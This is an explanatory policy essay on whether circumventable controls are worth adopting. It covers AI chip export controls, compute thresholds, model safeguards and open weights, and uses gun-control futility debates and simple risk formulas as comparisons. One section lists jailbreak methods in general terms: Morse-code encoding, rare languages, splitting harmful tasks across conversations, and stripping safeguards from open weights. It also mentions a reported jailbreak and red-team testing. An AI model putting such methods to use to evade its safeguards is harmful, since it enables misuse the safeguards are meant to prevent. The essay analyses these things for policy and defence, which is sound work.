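# Should safety measures that can be circumvented be adopted anyway?

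## What are leaky safety measures, and where does AI policy rely on them?

A leaky safety measure stops, slows or deters some of the conduct it targets, but some people get around it. For example, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand of them by the end of 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, publicly admitted the smuggling for the first time at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

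Some people think the smuggling shows that the ban has failed. Others think the ban needs enforcing, such as McGuire (2026), who in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* blames a compliance failure inside Nvidia and gaps in the rules, and looks to Congress to close some of the gaps. Calling the ban worthless because chips get through is a futility argument, the claim that a control is not worth adopting because its targets can get around it. The same argument comes up over most other controls on AI, since nearly all of them leak.

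### Circumvention, displacement and the counterfactual

Circumvention means getting the restricted thing despite the control, either by breaking the law or by using a gap in it. It can be hard to tell which is happening, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US government has investigated for diverting chips to China. McGuire, drawing on New York Times reporting, recounts that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred chip sales to any company headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money, yet it soon had a commitment from the Chinese firm Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

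Until November 2026, it was generally legal for a Chinese developer to rent time on American chips in a Malaysian data centre, even though the developer could not legally buy those chips. Because renting was legal, stricter enforcement would not have stopped it, and the Commerce Department had to write a new rule.

Displacement differs from circumvention. It happens when people who are blocked turn to another route, place or product that does some or all of the same harm. A Chinese laboratory that buys Huawei chips because it cannot buy Nvidia's has not circumvented the export controls, but how much the controls achieve depends on how good the substitute is. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" because they had given Chinese firms the determination and state support to develop faster. His objection was about displacement rather than smuggling, which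 Nvidia denied at the time.

Judging either kind of leak requires comparing the measure with what would have happened without it. For the chip controls, the fair comparison is with a world in which Chinese companies order what they like from Nvidia, not one in which no chip gets through, a standard almost any control would fail. Nobody can observe that world of open sale, and much of the dispute over chips is about what would happen in it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power, and that every delay in tightening controls gives some of that lead away. The other, Huang's, holds that tighter controls push China towards making its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group modelled a policy to suit each camp and concluded that neither would make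 sense until smuggling and unregulated remote access were shut down. So the leaks don't settle which camp is right, since even a government that wants to sell China computing power on its own terms would need to stop them.

### Some terms from AI

The AI models these controls deal with consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running huge quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting the weights step by step as its predictions improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, divides this work into two stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands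 of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and much more human labour.

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of the chips used for this are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for computer games. They suit AI because they perform many calculations at once, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that only a few companies can manufacture them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Running a finished model also takes compute, and "reasoning" models, which work through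 intermediate steps before they answer, take a good deal more.

A developer can keep a finished model private or release it in one of two main forms. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can see these requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot monitor requests to those copies, cut off their users or take the weights back.

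Developers use safeguards to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. These include training the model to refuse, filters that scan requests and answers, and monitoring for suspicious users. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Bengio and colleagues list several methods that have worked, including putting the request into Morse code, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these methods, but people keep finding new ones. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across a whole class of requests. With an open-weight model, a user may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove the safeguards from the weights.

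Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it spreads abilities quickly and cheaply. It also works on hosted models, because the student needs only the teacher's answers, which any customer can collect.

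### Four controls and how each one leaks

Export controls on chips restrict foreign buyers, especially Chinese ones, and the companies that might sell to them. They are meant to deny a rival state the compute for advanced AI, which is increasingly important to military and cyber power. The limits have changed several times. Since January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department has been willing to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not its best. The main leak is in the supply chain. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, who points out that chip designers often do not sell to the final customer. Several middlemen, such as server makers and resellers, may own a chip in turn, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

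A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act uses one, and so does SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models. The few companies that train the largest models must, for instance, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Thresholds are meant to catch dangerous models early without burdening small developers. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Thresholds are leaky because a capable model can fall below them, whether or not its developer intends to evade them. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting the model compute for longer when it answers, which does not count towards a training total. A model distilled from a larger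 one may also have a small training total, however much compute the larger one used.

Developers, sometimes under government pressure, restrict who may use their hosted models and for what, to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are the usual leak, though distillation can also copy a model's abilities into another model that the developer doesn't control. In a June 2026 case, a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model that might help people mount cyberattacks. The Commerce Department responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access for all users, in the United States as well as abroad. Two weeks later the department allowed a list of trusted firms and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that, according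 to Anthropic, the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

Withholding a model's weights keeps them from everyone outside the developer, including criminals who would strip out the safeguards and researchers who, as Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, use open models to examine AI and make it safer. The purpose is to avoid an irreversible step, because nobody can contain the weights once they are public. So far developers have mostly made this decision. American export rules have not covered published weights because, according to Reddie, no one can practically contain their distribution. Withholding leaks when another developer, perhaps in another country, publishes a model about as good and people download that one instead. This is displacement rather than circumvention.

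### What a control can be for

Senator Tim Scott, who chaired Huang's hearing, said of the route by which chips reach China that "that door must be locked" and the key thrown away (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He meant that no chip should get through. Real locks do much less than that. A burglar can pick or drill the lock on an ordinary front door, or break a window. People know this and lock their doors anyway. A lock keeps out passers-by who only try the handle. It also delays a determined burglar by some minutes, in which a neighbour may look out, and makes him bring tools and take more risk. If he does get in, the owner can see from the splintered frame that somebody has been there.

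A lock stops some attempts, slows others, makes attempts harder, and gives the defender information, and a control on AI may do the same. Almost every control that people find worth keeping is leaky in the same way, including passwords and tax law. Reddie makes this point about computer security in general, and argues that requiring perfect technical control might be incompatible with having useful advanced models at all.

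Scott had prevention in mind, but people who study enforcement have a more modest goal. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the goal is to detect and disrupt the large rings so that less is diverted later.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* judges that these controls delayed target countries' technological development without preventing them from acquiring the technology, and it advises policymakers to expect the same of chip controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise thinks that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

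Measures that make evasion harder often also produce information. One proposal in Congress would require exporters to verify where their chips are. In the version that Feldgoise and his co-authors found most cost-effective, trusted servers exchange signals with a chip and time the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip is near. Smugglers would have to spend money and effort to defeat the check, though Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling that would deter. A chip that turned up in the wrong place would still give investigators a lead, and presumably a chip that stopped replying would too. The other controls can also produce information. Under a threshold, developers send reports to a regulator, and the developer of a hosted model can notice a customer who keeps asking about the same software weakness.

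A control can fail at one of these purposes and succeed at another. Suppose a smuggling ring gets ten thousand chips into China and a location check exposes the ring a year later. The control did not stop that shipment, but it may have prevented later ones. Conversely, a ban might keep every Nvidia chip out of a country without slowing AI development there, if the local chips were just as good.

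## Does it follow that a control is pointless if it can be circumvented?

People usually make the futility argument in a sentence or two, for example that the chip ban is pointless because smugglers are getting chips into China anyway. The full argument has five steps.

1. The purpose of a control is to stop certain people from doing something harmful.
2. Those people can get around it.
3. So they will do as much harm with the control as without it.
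4. The control costs something, both to the government that enforces it and to the people who obey it.
5. So the control is not worth having.

It does not follow, because people who can get around a control may still do less harm than they would without it. They may not bother to evade it, may give up halfway, or may use so many resources on one attempt that they cannot make another. The argument needs the further premise that the control leaves its targets' behaviour more or less unchanged. That is sometimes true, but it is a factual claim that the existence of a workaround does not establish.

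The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) named this kind of argument the futility thesis in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*. He found that critics of the French Revolution's declaration of rights, the widening of the vote and the welfare state used the same few arguments. The perversity thesis is that a reform will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing fundamental. The jeopardy thesis is that it will do too much harm, typically by endangering some earlier achievement. His book on the subject, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, followed in 1991.

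Hirschman thought that the perversity and futility arguments owed much of their appeal to their bluntness. Anyone who argues jeopardy has to weigh one kind of benefit against a quite different kind of harm, which is hard to do and easy to dispute. This comparison is unnecessary when arguing futility, because a reform that achieves nothing has no benefit to weigh.

Recognising a futility argument does not refute it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, gives current examples, such as the claims that background checks on gun buyers would do no good and that one country's cuts in greenhouse gas emissions make no difference. He thinks people often make such claims without evidence, but he grants that the evidence sometimes supports them, and he wants more testing. His article partly criticised the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein,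 who had doubted the value of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. They replied in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* (2022) that it is not reactionary to say a measure fails when it does fail. They seem right. Hirschman's scheme gives some reason to be suspicious of an argument that people make so routinely, but it cannot show whether a particular control works.

Another problem with the argument is that its users compare the control with a perfect one. In a 1969 article the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which people compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one is inefficient. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage. Demsetz wanted people to compare real arrangements with each other, since all of them have flaws. People who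 judge the chip ban against a world in which no chip gets through are taking the nirvana approach.

According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz was criticizing his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow and worried that economists would spot a flaw in a market and assume that a government remedy would do better. So his criticism also applies to people who defend a control by pointing to the harm that happens without it, assuming the control would work as well in practice as it does on paper.

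### Gun control and the two markets

Cook and Leitzel (1996), two public policy scholars at Duke University, criticized the futility argument in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, written during the American debate over gun control in the 1990s. They found that opponents of gun control tended to argue that regulations cannot affect how easily criminals get guns, because regulations apply only to the formal market and criminals get their guns through informal channels. The formal market consists of legal sales by federally licensed dealers. The informal market covers illegal sales, thefts and private sales that are legal but unrecorded.

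The premise about criminals is largely true. In one survey, only about 15% of convicted felons said they had got their latest handgun from a licensed dealer. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the two markets share buyers and guns, so a change in one affects the other. Suppose a tax adds $25 to the price of every new gun. Some people who would have bought a new gun now look for a used one, which raises the price of used guns. Over the following years, fewer new guns enter circulation, which leaves fewer used ones to sell or steal and raises the price further. A teenager who buys a pistol from a friend therefore pays more for it, even though he has never paid the tax or met a licensed dealer.

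How well higher prices keep guns away from criminals depends on how much criminals care about the price. Cook and Leitzel accept that major drug dealers can pay almost anything. But most young criminals have little money and other things they want to buy. If guns were more expensive, they might sell a gun sooner, wait longer before replacing it, or leave it at home so the police don't take it. The evidence for this is indirect. Robbers used guns in only about a quarter of street robberies, although a gun is an obvious advantage, and a study of gang members in Rochester found that only a third had one.

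A common objection to gun control was that Americans already owned some 200 million guns, enough by one estimate to supply criminals for another century. Cook and Leitzel answer that careers in violent crime are short, so each new group of violent young people has to get its guns from somebody. If manufacture stopped, used guns would become much more expensive, as used cars would if nobody made new ones, and harder to steal.

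They also reject the premise that the law cannot reach informal sales. Legislators could require private sellers to go through a licensed dealer, who would check the buyer. Police could ask the armed people they arrest where they got their guns and trace the source.

Gun controls may still fail, and Cook and Leitzel are unusually explicit about when they would. The tax would be futile only if prices in the informal market rose very little, dangerous people went on owning as many guns as before, and the type of weapon made little difference to how deadly an attack is. It would be perverse only if many potential victims also gave up their guns, and those guns had been deterring a lot of crime. Cook and Leitzel treat all of these as factual questions that research could answer. They add that the claims against gun control are in tension, since if guns matter a great deal to people defending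 themselves, they presumably matter to attackers too.

They largely accept the futility argument for some rules. A tax, or a ban on one type of weapon, raises prices in the informal market even if nobody polices that market. A ban on selling to certain people, such as felons and minors, does not raise them, because an informal seller has no reason to charge a felon more than anyone else unless he fears prosecution. Waiting periods and record-keeping rules have the same weakness. By this reasoning, the chip export controls belong with the bans on certain buyers, since other customers can legally buy the same chips. If resellers ran no risk, a Chinese company would pay roughly what everyone else pays plus the cost of buying indirectly.

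Most of this argument relies on supply and demand, and Cook and Leitzel admit that good information about the informal market is scarce, but they cite a few results. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on transfers of machine guns, a prohibitive sum at the time. Cook and Leitzel credit the law with suppressing the Tommy gun, and automatic weapons were still relatively rare in criminal assaults sixty years later, even though people could convert semi-automatic rifles at home. In 1993 Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month. Afterwards, the likelihood that a traced gun had come from Virginia rather than another south-eastern state fell by 36%. Some of the trade may have moved, since Maryland later overtook Virginia as the top supplier of handguns used in violent crime in Washington, D.C.

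### Polsby's futility theorem

*The False Promise of Gun Control* (Polsby 1999), which *The Atlantic Monthly* first published in 1994, makes a better case against gun control than the syllogism does. Daniel Polsby was then a law professor at Northwestern University. Like Cook and Leitzel, he starts from prices, so it is fairly easy to see where he disagrees with them.

Somebody planning a robbery knows he will want a gun and will pay much more for one than a householder who will probably never need it. So when a law makes guns more expensive or harder to get, householders drop out of the market faster than robbers do. Criminals end up better armed relative to their victims than before, and they may realise it. Polsby concludes that gun laws either achieve nothing or, in the long term, provoke more violence. He calls this the "futility theorem", although Hirschman would call the part about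 more violence perversity.

Polsby thinks it "undeniable that gun-control laws work to an extent". Over two years, California's background checks turned away some 12,000 would-be handgun buyers because of past crimes, mental illness or drug abuse, and he finds it implausible that none of them was a potential killer. But he objects that this counts only the bad buyers whom the law stopped and leaves out its effect on everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a law deters one robber in ten and three householders in ten from buying a gun. There are fewer armed robbers, but each robber is now more likely to meet an unarmed victim. Whether violence rises or falls depends on how much robbers fear armed victims.

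Polsby also points out that Chicago had banned handgun sales since 1982, yet there were hundreds of thousands of unregistered guns in the city, because the suburbs and Indiana were a short drive away. He doubted that a national ban would do much better, because the American coastline is long and ten years of increasingly strict federal enforcement had failed to raise the street price of cocaine. He expected guns to be harder to police than drugs in one respect, since a drug user has to keep going back to a dealer, while someone who buys a gun takes the risk once.

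The disagreement is about how sensitive criminals are to price and how much armed citizens deter them, and neither side could measure either very well. *Firearms Costs, Firearms Benefits and the Limits of Knowledge* (Polsby, 1995) reviews some of the studies, including one that credited Washington's 1976 gun law with preventing 47 homicides and suicides a year. Polsby objects that the deaths fell almost immediately, before the law could have changed who owned guns, and that the study ended in 1988, when the city's murder rate was climbing. To him the data fit the view that a place's gun laws have little or nothing to do with its murder rate. But he also concedes that nobody can say for sure whether Washington would have been worse off without the law. That uncertainty weakens the claim that the law was futile as much as the claim that it worked, because a study too weak to detect an effect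 cannot rule one out.

### Four claims that people run together

People who object that a control "can be circumvented" may be making any of four claims, which range from weak to strong and need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some targets get around the control | One confirmed case |
| The most dangerous targets get around it | Who gets through, and how much of the expected harm would come from them |
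| They get around it at trivial cost | What evasion costs them in money, time, failed attempts and risk of arrest, compared with what they can afford |
| Blocking them produces something worse | What blocked people do instead, and how the resulting harm compares with a world without the control |

That some people evade a control says almost nothing about whether to have one, as with the lock on a front door.

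Circumvention is much more serious if the most dangerous people are the ones getting through. When a few capable groups account for most of the danger, a control can stop nearly everybody else and still do little good. The worry is greatest for harms so large that one success is a disaster, such as the release of an engineered pandemic. Street robbery is different, because keeping a gun from any one robber does some good. However, a list of known breaches is not enough to tell who is getting through, because the evaders whom investigators catch may be the clumsy ones, and the list omits people who gave up.

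A control may hinder even the most dangerous people who evade it. A military laboratory that gets its chips two years late and at twice the price has circumvented the ban, but it is still worse off than if it had ordered them from Nvidia. A control is futile only if it is so easy to get around that it stops, delays or deters hardly anybody, and if evaders leave no useful trail. A gun control comes close to this when a felon can buy a gun in an unpoliced market at the ordinary price. Illegal-market prices are good evidence of how much a control hinders evaders, so Polsby's cocaine example is important if he is right about it.

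The claim that blocking people makes things worse is the only one of the four that would justify scrapping a control that cost nothing to run. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that evasion is trivially easy. If people can evade a control without effort, they have no reason to change what they do, so the control cannot drive them to anything worse. Hirschman noticed the same conflict between arguing that a reform will backfire and arguing that it will have no effect, and observed that different critics generally make the two arguments. Polsby makes both by applying them to different people, arguing that gun control hardly affects criminals but disarms their victims. A critic of AI controls can do the same by showing that a rule burdens careful developers but does not restrain reckless ones.

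### Can one country restrain the AI frontier?

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, argues along these lines in *Regulating AI Development*. He thinks comprehensive regulation to restrain the development of more capable models is unworkable, because that work goes on in many countries and "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". He does not object to rules about how people use AI inside a country, for instance in hiring or medicine.

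Koonin thinks an international agreement would not solve the problem because nobody could verify it. Building nuclear weapons takes enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites can detect and inspectors can visit. Biological weapons take much less, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks inspectors have nothing comparable for AI. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, the methods are in published papers, and a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather.

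Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat. Koonin points to climate agreements, where countries have repeatedly fallen short of their promises even though the costs were mainly economic. A country that holds back on AI would give up military advantage as well. Restraint would also hurt doctors, farmers and patients, among others, whereas most citizens would notice no loss from giving up a nuclear weapons programme.

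He concludes from this that some approaches would be worse than useless. Democracies would openly keep to an agreement that authoritarian governments could ignore in secret, so it would hold back only the competitors of the countries that worry him most. A laboratory that found its country's supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model weights.

Koonin's argument is far stronger than a remark about smuggling, because he explains why evasion would be cheap and who would gain from it. One country's law does stop at its border, and Chicago's experience with handguns suggests that a local ban achieves little when the goods are on sale next door. But his evidence fits some models better than others. A rented cluster may well be enough to train a model of moderate size, while the largest training runs depend on huge stocks of scarce chips, which governments can watch and withhold.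 Koonin describes frontier development in one place as concentrated in a small number of private companies, and in another as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. If a few companies are well ahead, rules in one or two countries could bind most of the developers who matter, at least for a while, but the rules would achieve very little if hundreds of institutions are close behind.

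Koonin is also willing to accept measures that can be circumvented if they have other merits. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success because it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though it did not prevent it. He favours narrow agreements against AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons and against AI attacks on nuclear command systems. His model for these is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". At home, he would require frontier laboratories to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents and open them to a government body, so long as nobody pretends that this restrains developers abroad.

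His real objection to broader restraints is therefore the strongest claim in the table, that they would leave the world worse off by letting less accountable developers take the lead. To establish this, he would have to show that an American lead makes the world safer than slower development would, even if rivals slowed less. He relies mainly on the laboratories' democratic setting and what he calls their genuine safety research cultures, which will not be enough for people who think those laboratories are themselves the main danger.

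### "Something is better than nothing"

Defenders of controls that can be circumvented make the opposite mistake when they treat any reduction in harm as reason enough to adopt a measure. Cook and Leitzel also ask whether the benefit of gun controls is worth the fees, waiting and loss of privacy they impose on lawful owners. Polsby answers the slogan "If only one life is saved" by arguing that a law might save a few lives without reducing violent crime overall. The number of buyers a law has blocked, or of chips customs officers have seized, is also a poor measure of its benefit, because some of those buyers will have gone elsewhere and other chips may have replaced the seized ones.

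A weak measure can also reduce support for a stronger one. Chater and Loewenstein worry that nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, have this effect. They cite research in which nudges reduced support for more substantial policies, though by their account Sunstein questions their own study because it relied on a survey. They also report that the economist Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudges with Sunstein, responds that American politics is too broken for large reforms. He thinks people who hold out for them risk losing smaller gains. Whether a weak AI rule would crowd out a better one likewise depends on whether the better one has any chance of passing.

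A control that can be circumvented may also make people complacent. Koonin warns that governments aiming at comprehensive control of AI would waste resources and produce "the illusion of safety without substance". He has a milder worry of the same kind about his own proposal, because documentation rules that look simple in a statute often turn into complicated bureaucracy, and at worst into paperwork that companies complete for show.

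## How much protection does a measure give if some attempts get through?

Some harms add up. Ten ransomware attacks do roughly ten times the damage of one, so a measure that stops half of them does about half the good of a perfect one. With other harms, such as an engineered pandemic, one successful attempt is enough to cause a disaster, and a measure that stops half of the attempts may only postpone it. People who disagree about imperfect measures often have different harms in mind.

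### Harms that add up

Suppose 100 people a year would attempt some kind of fraud, each doing one unit of harm, and a new control blocks or deters 60 of them (the numbers are invented). If all 60 gave up, harm would fall by 60%. But if 30 of them turn to a substitute that does 80% as much harm, they do 24 units. The 40 people the control missed do another 40, so the total is 64 units instead of 100, a cut of 36%.

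To put this generally, let b be the share of attempts that the measure blocks or deters, d the share of the blocked people who turn to a substitute, and s the harm the substitute does as a fraction of the original harm. The harm that remains is (1 − b) + bds, so harm falls by

b(1 − ds).

In the example, that is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.36.

Displacement reverses the benefit only if ds is greater than 1. Since d is a share and cannot exceed 1, the substitute would have to do more harm than the original, and more than twice as much if only half of the blocked people switch. A critic who thinks a control backfires therefore has to name a worse substitute and show that enough people would use it. The formula covers only what the blocked people do, so any harm to bystanders, such as the harm Polsby thought gun laws did to householders, has to be counted against the control separately.

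The formula also treats all attempts as equally harmful. Suppose instead that five of the 100 fraudsters do half of all the damage, and that the control stops 60 of the other 95 but none of those five. The control still stops 60% of attempts, but those attempts account for only about 32% of the harm, so after the same displacement the benefit is 19% rather than 36%. So b should measure the share of harm that the blocked people would have done.

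Attackers can also respond by trying more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how many attacks a ransomware group must make to get the 12 or so paid ransoms a year it needs to sustain itself. If 10% of its attacks succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay, it must make 400 attacks a year. The estimate rests mostly on assumptions because there is little data on failed attacks, but a calculation from past successes gave a similar figure of 350.

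If better security halved the technical success rate to 5%, the same 400 attacks would bring in six ransoms, and the group would need 800 attacks to keep its income. If it has the staff and targets for that, its victims as a whole are no better off. If it can only manage 400, harm falls by half, or by more if the group breaks up because six ransoms cannot support it.

### Harms that need only one success

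For a single-breach harm, the important figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

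1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a measure cuts p from 10% to 1%, again with invented numbers.

| Attempts | Chance of disaster without the measure | Chance with the measure | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 36 |
| 25 | 93% | 22% | 71 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |

In every row, the measure stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, but its effect on the chance of disaster varies widely. It helps most at around 25 attempts and is almost useless at 1,000. With 100 attempts, it reduces the risk by about as much as it does with five, though people may conclude that it has failed because a disaster remains more likely than not.

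The protection a safeguard gives can depend on whether an attempt means one request or a whole campaign of them. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, argues that people should judge a model's safeguards against a campaign, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand requests will almost certainly fail for somebody willing to try a few thousand times. He estimates the chance of this by multiplying the number of tries by the chance that each one succeeds, which works only when the result is small. For 3,000 tries it gives 3, which cannot be a probability. The exact formula gives 95%, so his conclusion still holds.

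With n attempts a year, each with probability p of success, the average wait until the first success is about 1/(np) years. If a measure cuts p from 10% to 1%, the average wait rises from two years to twenty at five attempts a year, and from about five weeks to one year at 100 attempts a year. Even with a twenty-year average, there is about a 5% chance of disaster in the first year. The value of the extra time depends on how people use it.

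Displacement weakens a measure more when a single breach is enough to cause the harm. Suppose two of the five attackers switch to another route, where each has a 5% chance of success, while the other three each have a 1% chance. The probability that all five fail is 0.99³ × 0.95², or about 88%, so the chance of disaster is 12%. That is still far below 41%, but more than twice the 5% chance if nobody had switched.

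Attempts are probably not independent, because attackers copy each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a method that works for everyone, and that otherwise nobody gets through. Each attempt still has a 10% chance of success, and 100 attempts still produce ten successes on average. But the chance of at least one success is now 10%, instead of nearly 100% if attempts were independent. For a given p, shared methods therefore make a disaster that requires only one success less likely than the formula suggests, while harms that add up with each success come in bursts. In practice, sharing also raises p, because people who could never have found the method themselves can use it.

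### Making attempts more expensive

A measure can also reduce the number of people who try, or who keep trying long enough to succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, modelled this for a hypothetical AI developer worried that novices might use its hosted model to cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work.

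The developer first pays a "red team", people who attack a system in order to test it, to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time he invests, and how much time would-be attackers are willing to invest. The yearly risk is

a × D × P,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, and P is the chance of success averaged over attackers of differing patience. The safeguards do not make the task impossible for a novice who gets past them. They add the time he spends evading them to the time the task already takes, and some people run out of patience.

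Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to cause the harm. Fifty would give up after a month, 30 after three months, 15 after six months and five after a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. Without AI, the work takes eight months, so only five people finish and an average of 0.5 succeed. With an unguarded model, it takes two months, so 50 finish and an average of five succeed. If the model has safeguards that take another two months to evade, 20 finish and an average of two succeed.

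The AI model therefore adds 4.5 successes without the safeguards and 1.5 with them. The safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk, even though all 20 people who persisted got past them. Both figures exclude the half success that would have happened anyway. Clymer and colleagues make the same kind of subtraction, using a world where the developer has not released the model as their counterfactual.

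Clymer and colleagues also simulated a case in which somebody found a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because novices still needed months to do the work, so a developer that responded within one month would have been in time. This delay would not help against a harm that somebody could cause in a few days. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative assumptions. One assumption is that the AI model affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

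An obstacle that deters a novice may not deter an attacker with more money and patience. An attacker will go ahead if his expected gain, minus the cost of trying, is greater than what he could get by doing something else. Suppose a measure raises the cost of an attempt from $200 to $1,500, and the chance of success is 10%. A petty fraudster who would make $10,000 has an expected gain of $1,000, so he gives up. A government that values success at $100 million has an expected gain of $10 million, so it carries on unless another route is cheaper or more likely to work.

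Raising the cost of each attempt can help even against an attacker who is not deterred, if his budget is limited. A group with $15,000 can afford 75 attempts at $200 each but only ten at $1,500. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the group's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 53% to 10%.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, gives a simple model of an attacker and a defender who each choose how much effort to make. The result depends on how much effort costs each side relative to what it would gain by winning. If that ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to do only enough to keep him away. If it is lower for the attacker, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make the greatest effort he can. The same defence can therefore deter criminals but not a government agency.

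*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an action harder to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens the people who do it. Punishment can deter only people whom the authorities can identify and reach, so it may work well on a reseller in Singapore but hardly at all on a foreign intelligence service.

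Goertzel defends putting safeguards on the main public AI services because they make misuse harder, even though anyone can run an open-weight model without them. Attackers would have to set up their own copy, and he expects that most would not bother. He gives no figures for this. His expectation seems more plausible for casual fraudsters than for organised gangs, which can spread the cost of one copy over many crimes.

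### Several layers

People rarely rely on one control. A bank may have passwords, payment limits and staff who phone customers about odd transactions. If two layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attempts get through both. If the same method beats both layers, the second may add nothing, and up to 10% get through. In general, the share of attempts that get through is the share that beat the first layer multiplied by the share of those that also beat the second.

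The more safety measures are combined, the more it matters whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai also considered seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely and tentatively concluded that they might fail under many of the same conditions. One such condition is a developer's unwillingness to accept the trade-offs safety requires, which could remove several protections at once.

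They conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose the existing layer lets through 10% of attempts. One possible addition stops 95% of all attempts, but 40% of those that get past the existing layer also get past the new one. Another stops only 70%, but its failures are independent of the existing layer's. With the more reliable addition, 4% of attempts get through both layers, compared with 3% for the less reliable one.

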